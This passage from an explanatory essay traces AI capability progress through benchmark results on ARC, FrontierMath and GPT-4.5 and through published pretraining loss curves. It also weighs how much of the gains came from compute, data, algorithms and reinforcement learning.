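The first large gain came on ARC, the puzzle set that a user had cited to Altman as a counterexample. In December 2024 Chollet's organization, the ARC Prize, reported that a preview version of o3 had solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles at about $20 each. With 172 times the compute it solved 87.5%, which would cost about $3,400 a puzzle at the same price per unit of compute. GPT-4o had solved 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of ARC's public practice set, as the rules allowed, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format.

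The o3 that customers got in April 2025 was a different, cheaper model, which solved about 53% on its medium setting. It solved under 3% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that the ARC Prize had released a month earlier, although ordinary people could do the puzzles. Marcus had this kind of gap in mind when he argued that tests overstate what models can do. But by February 2026 Google was reporting about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 for a version of Gemini 3. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI reports 99.9% on it in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name.

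FrontierMath lasted a little longer. A month after six leading models had solved under 2% of it, OpenAI reported about 25% for the o3 preview, though Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, research-level problems on which the best model started at about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4 in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The scores of under 2% and 97.6% come from different problem sets, but the later set is harder, so comparing them probably understates the improvement. OpenAI had paid for the original benchmark and had access to most of its problems, which could have helped its models. That access cannot explain how GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems, because nobody had the answers to those.

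Depue's joke has held up well as a forecast. Models now score near the maximum on tests where scores were close to zero when Depue posted it. But the models with these high scores are all reasoning models, so the scores don't show how much pretraining contributed.

The evaluation group METR measures models by their time horizon, which has no maximum score. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

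### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without publishing its training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model, put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. The scores below are from OpenAI's launch post and include those of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost $1.10 and $4.40.

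| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests. Its clearest advantage over both GPT-4o and o3-mini was on SimpleQA, which requires a model to recall answers from its training text. On mathematics and coding, o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 at about 3% of the price per output token.

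Marcus concluded that pure scaling had failed. The usual reply was that GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as a larger base model should, and that it disappointed people because they were by then comparing it with reasoning models. Later figures support this reply. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and on Anthropic's version of it GPT-4o scores 127 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, so a gain of 10 points in nine months was faster than that trend. The comparison is loose, since it rests on two models and Anthropic's version of the index may differ from Epoch's. The reasoning model o1, which was already out, scores 142.5, which explains much of the disappointment.

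OpenAI still could not make the model profitable. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after the launch, and directed developers to the much cheaper GPT-4.1. Marcus's verdict is therefore right about what OpenAI could sell at that price, but wrong if it means that the larger base model brought no improvement.

### The published loss curves

More direct evidence about pretraining came on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures. He wanted developers to base shared safety standards on them, and accepted that they would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. His chart plots, by date, each base model's loss on held-out private code, which a model is unlikely to have memorized from the web. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, the GPT-4.5 team had already judged its model by loss on internal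 code.

Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Most of the figures in the next table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two charts. The losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The capability scores use Anthropic's version of the index.

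| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A loss of 0.91 means GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is about 47%.

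GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model on the chart until 2026, which is evidence against the idea that its extra compute was wasted. Its loss was only about 4% lower than GPT-4's, while the 2020 formula predicts an 11% drop for ten times the compute. This gap is weak evidence of a shortfall, because Kaplan's team did not fit the exponent to OpenAI's code, the formula sets no minimum loss above zero, and Karpathy's tenfold figure is approximate.

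After GPT-4.5 the loss went back up, presumably because OpenAI built its next products on smaller base models. Mowshowitz notes in his blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. People who said in late 2024 that OpenAI's released base models had stopped improving were therefore close to right, and the stall lasted another year.

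Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They left out the unreleased November model, which has an even lower loss.

Anthropic's curve also steepened. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three successive Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and a model that Anthropic had not yet released reached 0.225 in November. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year over the first two years and at a rate of about 0.043 a year over the last seven months. The second rate is probably a little too high, because it is measured from a released model to an unreleased one. Each lab measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026)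 points out, so Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models predict better than OpenAI's.

The exact shape of OpenAI's curve is open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. The flat stretch after GPT-4 might therefore hide some improvement. The change shouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, since both use the newer tokenizer. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of held-out text is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement.

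Ord has also raised the worry that recent models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov offers some reassurance in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using web text, code and a miscellaneous set. The three measurements agreed closely. But Ivanov was studying how loss relates to capability, and could not run OpenAI's models on other text. Anthropic's curve rules out an error peculiar to OpenAI, but not a shift toward code at both companies.

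### Capability without lower loss

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Inference compute must account for some of the rest. The scores of Anthropic's three Sonnet models also rose with no change in loss, from 130 to 133 and then to about 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

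Ivanov's study estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. He fitted a model that predicts a capability index from a base model's loss and release date. With loss held fixed, the index rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. The other half came with lower loss. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, pretraining still contributes about as much as everything else combined.

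The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 has not so far produced a proportionate jump in capability, though by this reasoning it should have. METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch index. Its researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Reinforcement learning may also have been contributing less by 2026, as Ord had predicted, with better base models making up the difference. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

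According to a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running forum thread, the pace of OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The commenter suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic took up later. If so, pretraining had little to do with the timing. Lower loss still seems to have practical value, since Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

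### Compute, data and methods

On the day OpenAI published its chart, the machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka wrote, "Pre-training is not plateauing." But in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) also wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Testing the scaling law requires that version, because a plot against dates can't separate the effect of extra compute from that of better data and methods.

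A forum commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI added compute and improved its methods at about the same time. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated to a model internally called Spud, around March 2026. Brockman had described Spud in similar terms. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than it had been using for pretraining, so it could quickly follow Spud with larger runs. This explanation fits the dates well and requires no unusual breakthrough, although gw presents it as the default and does not claim to have proved it. It is also consistent with the argument that a hardware shortage had delayed the next step in pretraining, though the step came somewhat sooner than that argument predicted.

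*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, is the best public attempt to separate the effects of better data from those of better methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because models trained on newer text predict different things well and their losses can't be compared fairly. Better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and better models had the same effect as using 3.7 times. These improvements were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times the compute. A lab could therefore have made considerable progress over those years without enlarging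 its training runs.

The largest run behind this result used only 10^19 FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the roughly 10^26 used in frontier training. Patel and Han suspect that selecting text carefully matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, since training at scale tends to become unstable or run out of memory. A comparison of small models can't capture this benefit. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data either, and how well it works may determine whether data can keep driving progress once labs have used up the web.

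Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so if Karpathy was right that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much, it used about 2 × 10^26. Most Claude models of 2026 would then have used less than half the compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn in 2025.

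Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which he thinks has made a training run's total compute a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss is. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.
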